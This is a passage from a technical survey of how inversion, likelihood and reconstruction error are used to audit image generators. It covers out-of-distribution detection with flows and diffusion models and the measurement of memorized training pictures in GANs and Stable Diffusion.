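Blending two faces produced convincing intermediate faces. Blending two pictures of any other class failed, as did blending pictures from different classes. The search had adjusted only the endpoints to match a target, so the generator determined what appeared in between.

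Blends across classes also contained the contours of human faces. Abdal and colleagues conjecture that the early layers always produce something like a face, which the later layers change beyond recognition when the image is of a car or a cat. This fits another of their experiments, in which they combined the first nine lists of one picture's latent with the last nine of another's. The second picture's colors and textures carried over, but if the first picture was not a face, its structure did not survive well. If the early layers had held that structure, it should have survived. They conclude that any type of image can be embedded in the latent space, but that only the embedding of faces is meaningful.

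A successful blend seems to be stronger evidence than a failed one. Blending also failed on StyleGANs trained on cats and on cars, which Abdal and colleagues attributed to the lower quality of those training pictures. All of these judgments were made by eye, on a small number of images.

Later work on editing found a more general trade-off between how closely a latent reproduces a photograph and how well the photograph can then be edited. *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* (2021) finds that the latent's closeness to W controls this trade-off. *Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images* (2021) likewise reports that W+ gives the most accurate reconstructions but worse edits than W. W+ improves the match by letting the search use latents that the generator never receives in ordinary use.

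### The size of the input

W+ differs from W mostly in size, giving the search 9,216 numbers to set instead of 512. A StyleGAN face has 1,024 × 1,024 pixels in three colors, or 3,145,728 numbers. A color thumbnail stored in 512 numbers could be 13 × 13 pixels, while one stored in 9,216 could be 55 × 55, large enough to recognize a car easily. The latent doesn't literally contain a thumbnail, but the comparison gives a sense of how much the search can specify.

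| Input that the search may change | Numbers in the input | Numbers in the image | Input as a share of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, W | 512 | 3,145,728 | 0.02% |
| StyleGAN, W+ | 9,216 | 3,145,728 | 0.3% |
| StyleGAN, W+ and noise maps | about 2.8 million | 3,145,728 | 89% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, starting latent | 16,384 | 786,432 | 2% (100% of the compressed image) |
| Normalizing flow for 32 × 32 pictures | 3,072 | 3,072 | 100% |

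The noise maps in the third row are arrays of random numbers that StyleGAN adds at each layer to vary small details such as hair. *Image2StyleGAN++* (2019) optimizes them as well as the latent. Optimizing the latent first and the noise maps afterwards gave a PSNR of 39.5 decibels, but optimizing the latent again lowered it to 20. Optimizing both together put too much of the picture in the noise maps, which the paper shows by replacing them with fresh random noise and looking at what remains. An auditor can use the same check on any method that adjusts several inputs at once.

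Stable Diffusion's starting latent is large enough to hold the whole compressed image. This is consistent with the results from networks with random weights. An untrained diffusion network can still reconstruct a celebrity's photograph, while an untrained StyleGAN, whose input is 0.3% of the size of the image, reconstructs images poorly.

Counting numbers is only a rough guide, though, because a single number can carry many bits of information or almost none.

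### Models that reconstruct everything

A normalizing flow is a generator built entirely from steps that have exact inverses, so its latent must be the same size as the image. One common step, the affine coupling layer, splits the numbers into two parts, a and b. It leaves a unchanged and replaces b with

b′ = (b + t(a)) · exp(s(a))

where s and t are neural networks. To undo this, the program computes s(a) and t(a) again from the unchanged part:

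b = b′ · exp(−s(a)) − t(a)

The program never has to invert s or t, so the step is reversible whatever their weights are. EDICT, the two-copy diffusion method, uses the same technique.

Every possible image therefore has exactly one latent, from which the flow reconstructs it perfectly apart from rounding. Asim, Daniels and colleagues (2019), in *Invertible generative models for inverse problems*, consider this an advantage for restoring damaged or incomplete pictures, because a flow can represent unusual images, including ones unlike its training data, that a GAN may be unable to produce. In an audit, a flow's perfect reconstruction is as uninformative as EDICT's about what the model learned.

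A flow offers another measure, because it can compute the exact density p(x) of any image x. This is the density of the image's latent multiplied by the volume term, the factor by which the mapping from image to latent changes volume near x. Developers train flows to assign high density to the training images, so one would expect images unlike the training data to have low density.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that a model can assign higher likelihood to images unlike its training data than to new images like it. They trained Glow, a flow model, on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles. They then measured its likelihood on new CIFAR-10 pictures and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The new CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389,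 where lower means more likely. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the gap of 1.075 adds up to about 3,300 bits, which makes the average house number more likely by a factor of around 2^3,300.

The same thing happened when Glow was trained on pictures of clothing (2.958) and tested on handwritten digits (1.833), and it also happened with an autoregressive image model and with VAEs. But in the other direction, a Glow trained on house numbers did not assign a higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images.

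### Why foreign images can be more likely

House numbers and handwritten digits are simpler images than the training data. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, tested whether simplicity raises likelihood. They started with images of pure noise and simplified them by averaging over larger and larger blocks, until each image was a single color. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 assigned the images a higher likelihood at every step. Across a dozen collections of images, the correlation between likelihood and compressed file size was below −0.9, so sorting the images from smallest to largest compressed file would give nearly the same order as sorting them from most to least likely under the model.

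They propose subtracting the compressed size:

score(x) = −log₂ p(x) − (compressed size of x in bits)

A high score means the model describes the picture badly compared with a general-purpose compressor. Researchers usually evaluate such scores by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random image from a different dataset scores higher than a random image of the training kind. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and a value near 0 means the ranking is backwards. For Glow, the correction raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950. It helped less with CIFAR-100, whose photographs are very similar to those in CIFAR-10, raising the AUROC from 0.582 to 0.736.

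Even a perfect model can prefer foreign images. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from an identity that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem published in 2022. For training data P, foreign data Q and a model p, it reads

average of log p on P − average of log p on Q = KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P)

The entropy H measures how varied the data are, and the divergence KL measures how far the model is from each kind of data. For a perfect model, KL(P‖p) is zero, so the foreign images are more likely on average whenever H(P) exceeds H(Q) by more than KL(Q‖p). This can happen when the foreign data are much less varied than the training data.

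Kim and Yoon's method adds noise to each test image, and adds more when a separate recognition network rates the image as less like the training data. This restores the expected order of likelihoods. But the method worked about as well when they gave the flow only the noise, without the image, which suggests that the order depends much more on entropy than on content. It also means that the recognition network was what detected the images unlike the training data.

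*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) examines flows built from coupling layers and finds part of the explanation in what they learn. Training rewards a large scale s, but the flow can only use one if the shift t accurately predicts the part of the image that the layer is about to change. Neighboring pixels usually have similar colors, so a network trained on clothing could also predict the missing pixels of a handwritten digit. The outline of a digit was visible in its latent. The paper also shows that a flow can tell two collections of images apart if trained to do so, so the problem is what ordinary training favors.

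None of this explains why a flow never generates house numbers if it assigns them such high likelihoods. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) argue that a likelihood is a density, which must be multiplied by volume to give a probability. Their example is a mixture of two thin clouds of points in three dimensions, one spread out in two directions and the other in one. Suppose each cloud has a width of 1 in the directions where it spreads out and 0.0001 in the rest, and that one sample in a thousand comes from the second cloud. The density at the center of the second cloud is then ten times higher than at the center of the first. Simple images vary in fewer directions, so they can likewise have a high density and almost no probability. Kamkari and colleagues found the paradox in diffusion models as well as flows, and they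 detect images unlike the training data by combining the likelihood with an estimate of the number of directions of variation.

This gap between the most probable latent and a typical one also came up with Stable Diffusion's starting latents. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposes flagging images whose likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low. This method misses images unlike the training data if their likelihood is ordinary.

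For an audit, the most awkward detail is where the extra likelihood came from. In the standard Glow, the latents of house numbers were slightly less probable than those of CIFAR-10 pictures, and the volume term more than made up for it. Memorization should show up in that same term. A strong squeeze around an image may therefore mean that the model memorized it, or only that the image is simple. (The volume term isn't essential to the paradox. Nalisnick and colleagues also built a Glow in which it is the same for every image, and the house numbers still came out ahead.)

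### Using noise to restrict the input

Engineers nevertheless use reconstruction error to detect images unlike the training data, for instance to stop a medical system from analyzing the wrong kind of scan. The older approach trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short code and rebuilds it. The length of the code is hard to choose. If it is too short, the network rebuilds even familiar images poorly, and if it is too long, the network can copy any image.

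*Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* (Graham, Nachev and colleagues, 2022) uses noise to limit how much information about the test image a diffusion model receives. The method adds noise to the image at 100 levels and has the model denoise each version. It compares each result with the original by mean squared error and by LPIPS, which gives 200 measurements. It then expresses each measurement as a number of standard deviations from the average for held-out images of the same kind as the training data, and averages all 200.

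This procedure differs from inversion in an important way. DDIM inversion computes a starting latent that preserves the picture, but random noise destroys part of it. With pixel values between −1 and 1, a noisy version at signal level ᾱ can carry at most

½ · log₂(1 + ᾱ / (1 − ᾱ)) bits per number

on average. For a picture of 3,072 numbers, that is 1,536 bits at ᾱ = 0.5, about 233 bits at ᾱ = 0.1 and only 22 bits at ᾱ = 0.01. The model has to supply the rest.

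Graham and colleagues' diffusion method worked well on many pairs of datasets. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, it detected images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.979. An autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 scored only 0.032, because it nearly always reconstructed the simpler house numbers better than CIFAR-10 images. When trained on house numbers instead, the autoencoder detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.994. On six kinds of medical scan, the diffusion method's AUROC never fell below 0.993.

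The choice of error measure made a large difference. With mean squared error alone, the diffusion method's AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers was 0.402, worse than guessing, while LPIPS alone gave 0.985. The recognition network that LPIPS uses may account for part of that improvement.

Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, compared this method with newer ones on twelve pairs. DUO, their own detector, combines reconstruction error with a measure of sensitivity, which is how strongly the activations inside the network respond to small changes in the noisy image. These are some of the AUROCs:

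| Training images | Foreign images | Graham and colleagues' method | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity faces | House numbers | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.944 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces | 0.642 | 0.872 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.618 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-100 | Celebrity faces | 0.496 | 0.544 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.462 | 0.657 |
| Average of all twelve pairs | | 0.817 | 0.897 |

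Other detectors examine the path an image takes as noise is added, rather than reconstructing the image. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) describes this approach as recent. DiffPathV2, a 2025 method of this type, averaged 0.810 in Javid and colleagues' comparison. It separated celebrity faces from CIFAR-10 perfectly but scored 0.483 for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10.

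Javid and colleagues also prove why reconstruction error can rank images backwards. They consider the best possible denoiser for the training images and split the difference in average error into two parts:

error on foreign images − error on training images = (difficulty of foreign images − difficulty of training images) + mismatch

The difficulty of a collection of images is the error that remains even with the best denoiser for that collection. The mismatch is the extra error from using a denoiser suited to other images, and it is never negative. But if images unlike the training data are easy enough to denoise, their lower difficulty outweighs the mismatch, and the model denoises them with less error than the training images.

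An example with single-number "images" shows this. Every training image is either −1 or +1, and the foreign one is 0. Under heavy noise (ᾱ = 0.1), the noisy input gives little indication of which training value it came from, so the denoiser's best estimate is close to 0. Its average squared error is then about 0.90 on the training values and 0.09 on the foreign one. Under light noise (ᾱ = 0.9), the input usually identifies the training value, and the error is under 0.01 on the training values and about 0.7 on the foreign one. The noise level alone therefore determines whether the foreign value has a lower error than the training values. Measuring sensitivity helps because a small change to an input near 0 shifts the estimate toward −1 or +1, which reveals that the estimate is an average of the two.

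All of these detectors need held-out examples of the training data for calibration, which an outside auditor may not have. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) uses diffusion reconstruction error to flag situations and actions that are unfamiliar to a system that learns from recorded data. It sets its cutoff at a chosen percentile of the reconstruction errors on the training data. The cutoff therefore controls the rate of false alarms on familiar data but doesn't limit how much unfamiliar data the detector misses.

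### What a failed reconstruction can show

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, use inversion to identify what a generator left out. They studied Progressive GANs trained on churches and bedrooms, and used a segmentation network to label every pixel in 10,000 generated and 10,000 real pictures. The church generator produced too few people, cars and fences. They then inverted real photographs containing those things to see how the generator would reconstruct them.

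A failed inversion might be the search's fault, and ordinary gradient search did fail on this 15-layer generator, even on pictures that the generator had made. Bau and colleagues therefore made the search easier. They split the generator into early layers and late layers, called the late part G_f, and searched for the values that pass between the two instead of the original latent. Any image that the whole generator can produce, G_f can produce too:

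range(G) ⊂ range(G_f)

If G_f can't produce a picture, neither can G. A failure is more informative when the input is larger, because the search had more freedom, though a success is less informative.

They checked the search on 100 generated images, which the generator can certainly produce, and it rebuilt them with an accuracy above 99%. This check is what allows them to blame the generator for a failure on a photograph. If the generator could produce the photograph, the search would probably have found it, as it did for the generated images. (It is less clear that G_f itself can't produce the photograph, since the search stays close to values that the early layers would normally supply.)

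Large human figures disappeared completely from the reconstructions, and the background filled their place. The generator left people out rather than drawing them badly, even though they appear in its training pictures.

Bau and colleagues also tried to reconstruct photographs unrelated to the training data. The bedroom generator turned a dining table with a white tablecloth into something like a bed with a white sheet, and it did poorly on outdoor scenes. The church generator did better outdoors than indoors. These distortions reveal more about what each generator learned than an average error would. They warn that their method can't show what a generator is able to produce, since G_f may produce pictures that the whole generator can't. To test that, they recommend searching over the original latent.

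### Comparing pictures of equal difficulty

The easiest way to remove the effect of complexity is to turn a picture upside down. This leaves the picture just as complex, but a model trained on upright pictures has seen few like it. Graham and colleagues tried this with a model trained on celebrity faces. Their method detected upside-down faces with an AUROC of 0.933, compared with 0.579 for a flow's likelihood and 0.532 for an autoencoder. It scored 0.503 on mirrored faces, which is about chance, as it should be because mirrored faces look like ordinary ones. The method did much worse on upside-down CIFAR-10 pictures (0.632) and house numbers (0.582).

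In Image2StyleGAN, a face rotated by 180 degrees had a loss of 0.599, about twice the average for upright faces. Complexity can't explain that difference, so even in W+, fidelity carries some information about what the generator learned, though less than the gap between faces and paintings would suggest.

For most targets, an upside-down version wouldn't answer the auditor's question. The closest substitute is a set of pictures that are unlike the training data but compress to about the same size as the target. The auditor has to reconstruct them and the target with the same inversion method and a restricted input. If the target comes out clearly better, the model has probably learned something about pictures of that kind. The auditor still needs to compare the target with held-out pictures to tell whether the model learned that particular one.

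## Measuring memorized images by inversion

In 2019, Webster and colleagues searched for the closest image that a generator could make to each real picture, and compared the results for training and held-out pictures. They did this for GANs and several other generators. Until then, researchers who wanted to show that a GAN had not simply stored its training pictures usually printed some generated images beside the most similar training images. That check easily misses copies, because even a mirrored copy of a training picture is far from the original under an ordinary pixel distance.

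They summarize a set of pictures Y by its median recovery error:

MRE(Y) = median over y in Y of [ min over z of ‖y − G(z)‖² ]

and compare the two sets by a normalized gap:

gap = (MRE(held-out) − MRE(training)) / MRE(held-out)

A gap of 0 means no difference, and a gap near 1 means inversion recovers the training pictures almost perfectly compared with the held-out ones. Webster and colleagues use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the difference could be due to chance. At every error level, the test compares the share of training pictures below that level with the share of held-out pictures below it, and keeps the largest difference. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if both sets of errors came from the same distribution. They report overfitting when p is below 1%.

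They also needed a model that was sure to memorize. Generative latent optimization (GLO) has no discriminator. It assigns each training picture a fixed random latent and trains the generator to turn each latent into its picture, which for a small collection is not far from a lookup table. These are the results for celebrity faces, with Progressive GAN (PGGAN) for comparison:

| Model | Training pictures | Median error, training | Median error, held-out | Gap | p-value |
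|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLO | 128 | 0.00099 | 0.0330 | 97% | about 0 |
| GLO | 1,024 | 0.00195 | 0.0081 | 76% | about 0 |
| GLO | 8,192 | 0.00300 | 0.0036 | 18% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| GLO | 26,000 | 0.00427 | 0.0044 | 4% | 0.21 |
| PGGAN | 26,000 | 0.0331 | 0.0339 | 2% | 0.22 |

The test detects memorization in GLO, as expected, and the gap shrinks as the number of training pictures grows. None of the ordinary GANs had a detectable gap. A CycleGAN, which translates pictures from one kind to another and back, had a gap of 26% even with 4,096 training pictures.

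Memorization is measured by the difference in reconstruction error between training faces and unseen faces, not by the absolute error. GLO trained on 26,000 faces reconstructs unseen faces with about an eighth of PGGAN's error, yet neither model shows detectable memorization. GLO's error seems to be low because the model is less selective about what it can reconstruct. On slightly distorted faces, PGGAN's error rose to 0.0465, while GLO's stayed at 0.0044. An auditor who treated any error below 0.005 as a sign of memorization would therefore conclude that GLO had memorized every face, including those outside its training set.

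The search sometimes failed. Webster and colleagues count a reconstruction as plausible if its mean squared error is below 0.1. For one GAN, a single search met this threshold for 68% of training pictures, and ten restarts from random latents met it for 98%. A single search succeeded about as often for held-out pictures (67%), so the failures would obscure a difference between the two groups more than create one.

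Inversion recovered none of the images generated by a PGGAN trained on bedrooms, and Webster and colleagues left such networks out of their analysis. Their finding that every generator could rebuild its own images therefore covers only the networks they kept. One of these, a GAN also trained on bedrooms, had a median error of 0.0703 on its own images, far above the 0.025 they require for a verbatim copy and almost as high as on held-out photographs (0.0710). A search that does so badly on images the generator can certainly make would probably miss memorized ones too, so the network's p-value of 0.37 is weak evidence against memorization.

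### Extraction by sampling

Comparing groups can also miss memorization that affects only a few pictures. With 2,000 pictures on each side, a difference must be about 5 percentage points to be significant at the 1% level in a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, so the test would usually miss a generator that stored one training picture in a hundred. Known memorized pictures are far rarer than that in a large text-to-image model.

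Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, found such pictures by sampling, without inversion. They count a training picture x as extractable only if an efficient algorithm that does not receive x can produce a near-copy of it. This condition rules out the photocopier and every search guided by the target picture, including inversion.

Stable Diffusion was trained on 160 million pictures. Carlini and colleagues selected 350,000 that had near-duplicates in the training set, since duplicated pictures are much more likely to be memorized, and generated 500 images from each caption. Different starting latents normally give different images, so the method flagged a probable copy when at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical to one another. From Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen together, the researchers extracted over a hundred near-identical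 copies of training pictures, including portraits of individual people and company logos.

A hit of this kind is strong evidence of memorization, because a caption of a few words doesn't hold enough information to specify a photograph. A miss is only weak evidence against it, since a caption that reproduces its picture 1% of the time will yield five copies in 500 images on average, and has only about a 3% chance of yielding ten or more. The method also depends on knowing the captions, and this search of Stable Diffusion covered only pictures with near-duplicates. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) reduced the computation needed for extraction by several orders of magnitude and published the prompts, which most of the later inversion experiments use as their list of known memorized pictures.

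Inversion needs no caption and can examine any picture, but the auditor has to show that the search itself did not supply the picture.

### Measuring a region of latents

One latent that produces a picture says nothing about how many others do. Ma, Li and colleagues (2024), in *An Inversion-based Measure of Memorization for Diffusion Models*, therefore fit a whole distribution of latents. Their score, InvMM, gives each number in the latent its own normal distribution, with mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i. The search looks for the distribution closest to the standard one (mean 0 and standard deviation 1) from which every draw still produces the target. It measures closeness by the KL divergence:

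InvMM = ½ · Σ (μ_i² + σ_i² − ln σ_i² − 1)

A low score means strong memorization. If every draw from the fitted distribution reproduces the picture, then at least a fraction e^(−InvMM) of all random latents do too. This follows because the KL divergence cannot increase when we keep only whether each latent reproduces the picture, and the divergence that remains equals −ln of the share of latents that do. A score of 0 then means that every latent produces the picture, and a score of 7 means that at least about 1 in 1,100 does.

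Suppose a picture requires 100 of the latent's numbers to vary half as much as usual and leaves the others free. Each of the 100 contributes ½ · (0.25 + 1.386 − 1) = 0.318, so the score is about 32, which guarantees a share of only 1 in 7 × 10¹³. Sampling would never find a picture that rare, but the score can still rank it against other pictures.

The guarantee works in only one direction. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that independent normal distributions may fit the shape of the true region of latents badly. The real share could then be much larger than the score implies, so a high score is poor evidence that a picture was not memorized.

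The algorithm starts from the standard distribution. At each step it draws noise from the current distribution, mixes it into the target at a random noise level and has the model predict the clean picture. It then adjusts the means and standard deviations to reduce

prediction error + λ · InvMM

The weight λ sets how strongly the search penalizes moving away from the standard distribution. Every 10 or 50 steps, the program checks the prediction error. If the error has stopped falling, the program halves λ. Otherwise, it raises λ slightly. The search stops as soon as the generated images match the target. If they don't match within 2,000 steps, the score is infinite.

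When λ was fixed at 1 instead of adjusted, the search failed on 92.4% of the pictures in one collection of celebrity faces. The search always succeeded with λ at 0, but the fitted distributions were further from the standard than necessary, which understates memorization.

SSCD, a network built to detect copied images, determines whether two images match. The paper is not quite clear about how many of the generated images must match. It counts the search as successful if any of them does, but also says that a picture reproduced by only some draws counts as a failure. The guarantee about the share of latents requires nearly all the generated images to match.

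### What InvMM found

Ma and colleagues tested InvMM on a small diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. They treated 99 training pictures that had appeared in a million random samples as memorized, and compared them with 1,000 other training pictures. InvMM separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.997. At a cutoff that wrongly flags 1% of the comparison pictures, it found 89.9% of the memorized ones, while the ordinary training loss found 41.4%. These figures depend on corrections the researchers made by hand, because SSCD works badly on such small pictures.

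For Stable Diffusion 1.4, they assembled three sets:

- 76 "confirmed" pictures from Webster's list, which their own captions bring back
- 50 "suspicious" pictures, which are heavily duplicated in the training data but which their captions do not bring back
- 50 "normal" pictures, chosen at random

InvMM detected 84.2% of the confirmed memorized images with the false-positive rate capped at 1%, which allows no false positives among the 50 normal images. When the captions were provided, InvMM detected memorized images perfectly, but so did a test based on the training loss.

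In a text-to-image model, the search also has to choose a prompt. Ma and colleagues let each of the 75 token positions hold a weighted blend of all 49,408 vocabulary entries. The blends that worked best didn't correspond to real words, and rounding each one to an actual token produced unrelated pictures. They also tried AutoPrompt and PEZ, two methods that search for real tokens, but both failed on four pictures that the model reproduces almost every time when given their captions. Failing to find a prompt made of real words is therefore not evidence that the model hasn't memorized the picture.

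Their most convincing experiment leaves the starting latents random and searches only over the blended prompt. For 61 of the 76 confirmed pictures, the best prompt reproduced the picture from all 100 random latents, and for the other 15, it did so from 5 to 96 of them. The search also reproduced three of the suspicious pictures, which sampling with captions had missed, from 53, 87 and 100 latents. It reproduced none of the normal pictures, so the blended prompts could not reproduce arbitrary pictures within the 500 steps allowed. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose developers removed duplicates from the training data, the search found similar pictures but no copies.

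InvMM is less reliable at ranking pictures within a group. In one experiment, Ma and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 faces, with 600 of them repeated 20 times. Random sampling reproduced 375 faces. They compared these with the 375 faces that had the lowest InvMM scores, and the number of faces on both lists divided by the number on either was 0.434. Two random lists of 375 out of 600 would give about 0.45, so if the ranking covered those 600 faces, the score did no better than chance at identifying which ones appear in samples. They attribute the low overlap to the small number of samples, 10,000. On CIFAR-10 the overlap was 0.817, where chance would give about 0.05. The score seems to separate strongly memorized pictures from ordinary ones without measuring finer differences.

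The comparison with membership is awkward for InvMM. Some faces that the model had never seen got better scores than some of its training faces, and the search reproduced them almost identically. Ma and colleagues say that these held-out faces are memorized more than some members. But a model can't have memorized a picture it never saw, at least as Cooper and colleagues define the term. What InvMM measures is how easily the model reproduces a picture, and memorization is one reason among several why that may be easy. A score for a single picture needs the same held-out comparison that Webster and colleagues made for groups. (The held-out faces here came from a different collection than the training faces, so they are not an ideal match either.)

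### Memorized pictures that reconstruct badly

In *Image-Level Memorization Detection via Inversion-Based Inference Perturbation*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025) look for almost the opposite sign of memorization. They noticed that replacing the caption with a meaningless prompt such as "ata" partway through generation hardly changes an ordinary picture but makes a memorized one lose some of its texture and color.

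Their method turns this into a test that needs only the picture. It inverts the picture with an empty prompt, but stops at step 20 of 50, where the latent still holds the main content. It then takes a random prompt and tunes its vectors so that they alter the model's noise predictions as little as possible, while staying close to the vectors of the empty prompt. Finally it regenerates the picture with the tuned prompt and measures two things. One is how far the result lies from the original compressed image. The other is the average size of

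ε(tuned prompt) − ε(empty prompt)

along the way. Both are larger for memorized pictures.

Jiang and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 152 memorized training pictures, 1,200 training pictures that showed no sign of memorization and 1,200 pictures from outside the training set. These are the results for memorized against other training pictures:

| Method | AUROC | Memorized pictures found at 1% false alarms |
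|---|---|---|
| Difference from the original after perturbation | 0.999 | 98.7% |
| Size of the prompt's effect | 0.995 | 84.2% |
| Plain DDIM inversion | 0.938 | 38.8% |
| SecMI, a membership test | 0.584 | 0% |

Membership tests do badly here because both groups were in the training set. A test that detects only membership should therefore score about 0.5.

This result does not necessarily contradict InvMM, because InvMM looks for the most favorable prompt and Jiang and colleagues deliberately use an unrelated one. A memorized picture may be tied so closely to its caption that the right prompt produces it from almost any latent, while the wrong prompt makes it harder to reconstruct. Still, an auditor who assumed that memorized pictures are always the easiest to reconstruct would get the ranking backwards in this test.

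The groups were unusually easy to tell apart because Jiang and colleagues left out pictures with intermediate similarity scores. SSCD scores how similar two images are, and a score above 0.7 usually means a copy. The memorized pictures scored above 0.7, and the ordinary training pictures scored below 0.15. When the researchers widened the memorized group to the 1,626 pictures above 0.4, which added partial copies, the detection rate at 1% false alarms fell to 68.9%. It was 48.9% for a similarly widened group on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

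A 1% false-alarm rate is high for screening a whole training set. If those 1,626 pictures were the only memorized ones among Stable Diffusion's 160 million, the test would correctly flag about 1,100 of them and wrongly flag 1.6 million others. The test makes more sense for a picture's owner who already has reason to suspect that the model copied it.

The test may also detect some visual quality that heavily duplicated pictures share rather than memorization, since the comparison groups were not matched for content or complexity. One check would be to run it on the same pictures with a model from which they had been removed. If the test still flagged them, it would be responding to a visual quality of the pictures.

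### Searching after an attempted removal

*Finding Dori*, by Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), describes an attempt to build such a model and a search that tests whether the removal worked. Earlier methods had tried to remove memorized pictures from Stable Diffusion by pruning, or setting to zero, the weights that respond most strongly to their captions. *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located and Deleted* (2024) reported that pruning stopped the model from copying the pictures and concluded that memorization is located in a compact and possibly unique part of the network.

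Kowalczuk and colleagues looked for other inputs that would bring back the pictures. They started from the vectors that represent the original caption and adjusted them by gradient descent to reduce the ordinary training loss on the memorized picture. Each step used fresh random noise at a random level, so the finished vectors had to produce the picture from almost any starting latent. This prevents the search from storing the picture in the latent, but the search can still store it in the vectors.

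They generate ten images from each set of vectors and count a picture as reproduced if SSCD rates at least one of them above 0.7. NeMo and Wanda are two pruning methods, and the last column is a control:

| Search steps | After NeMo | After Wanda | Pictures not memorized, unpruned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 73% | 2% | 0% |
| 10 | 79% | 18% | 0% |
| 50 | 99% | 73% | 2% |
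| 100 | 100% | 86% | 8% |
| 150 | 99% | 91% | 25% |

Pruning had mostly cut the link between the caption and the picture. After NeMo, a single step of the search brought back almost three quarters of the pictures. Pruning ten times as many weights with Wanda stopped the search but badly damaged the quality of the model's other images.

The control column shows why the number of steps matters. At first, the search could not reproduce pictures that the model had not memorized, but after 1,000 steps it had reproduced all 100 ordinary photographs that the researchers tried. They expected this because the search can set 59,136 numbers, while the compressed image has only 16,384. The evidence of memorization is therefore how quickly the search finds vectors that produce the picture, not whether such vectors exist, so the researchers limited the search to 50 steps.

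They tried restricting the vectors' norms instead. The vectors for ordinary captions have norms close to 250, and in their tests no real prompt went below 220 or above 280. Keeping the norm under 280 only raised the number of steps needed for an arbitrary picture from about 500 to 2,000, and keeping it under 220 raised the number to 10,000. As with starting latents, restricting vectors to a typical size limits the search much less than one might hope. Under the strictest limit, the search still recovered memorized pictures within 50 steps.

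Images generated by the model are a good control because the model can produce them but they are not training pictures. The search needed about 200 steps for these, compared with about 500 for ordinary photographs and only a handful for fully memorized pictures. This suggests that the speed of the search reflects more than the model's ability to make the picture.

But the number of steps depends on the step size, the optimizer and the starting point as well as the model. For one memorized picture, all 100 searches from random vectors succeeded within 50 steps, so a good starting caption is not essential. Another model, or the same model with other settings, would need its own controls. Kowalczuk and colleagues ran the control in the table on the unpruned model, but the pruned models would have been a closer comparison.

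They then tried to remove the pictures by retraining all the model's weights. At each stage they searched for vectors that brought a memorized picture back, and trained the model to respond to those vectors with a similar but different picture. Afterward, the 50-step search recovered 2% of the pictures, and the model's overall image quality did not suffer. The retrained model comes close to the best control, a model that never had the pictures, and the result shows that 50 steps are not enough for the search to produce the pictures on its own.

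The comparison is imperfect because the model was trained specifically to resist this kind of search, and it might have learned to do so while keeping some trace of the pictures. Few of them came back after further training on other pictures (the rate rose to 3%), which is evidence against this possibility but does not rule it out.

A search restricted to real words found nothing after pruning, just as AutoPrompt and PEZ had found nothing for Ma and colleagues. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) may partly explain this. It finds that the vectors filling the unused positions after a short prompt play a dominant role in memorization. Unlike a search over vectors, which can set them to any value, a search over words can change them only indirectly.

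The same paper notes that nobody has systematically examined newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX for memorization. Most of the evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has a large public list of memorized pictures. Researchers have also tested 2.0 and 2.1, but with fewer known examples.

### Simple, duplicated and widely copied pictures

Most of these tests would probably count a plain white square as memorized, even if the model had not stored any particular white square. With the prompt "plain white background", a good model should produce nearly the same image from every latent. Sampling would find hundreds of matching images, InvMM would be close to 0, and a search over vectors would need few steps or none.

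*A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (2024) describes the difference in terms of local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which a picture can vary and still belong to the distribution. This number is large for a portrait and small for a white square. The framework compares the dimension around a picture in the model with the dimension in the true data:

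- If the model's dimension is lower, the model has failed to learn variation that really exists. This is memorization by overfitting.
- If the two are equal and both small, the model is right, and the data themselves leave little room for variation.

*Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (2026) argues that naturally simple parts of a picture should not count as undesirable memorization. Inversion alone does not separate memorization from this simplicity, so an auditor again needs to compare the target with held-out pictures that are equally simple.

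Duplicates are harder to classify. *A Geometric Framework* counts memorization caused by duplicates as a product of the data, while *Localizing Memorized Regions* treats repetition as a fault in data collection, distinct from natural simplicity. The second view seems more useful for an audit, because a portrait that appears a thousand times in a training set is no simpler than one that appears once, and a model that reproduces it has still stored it.

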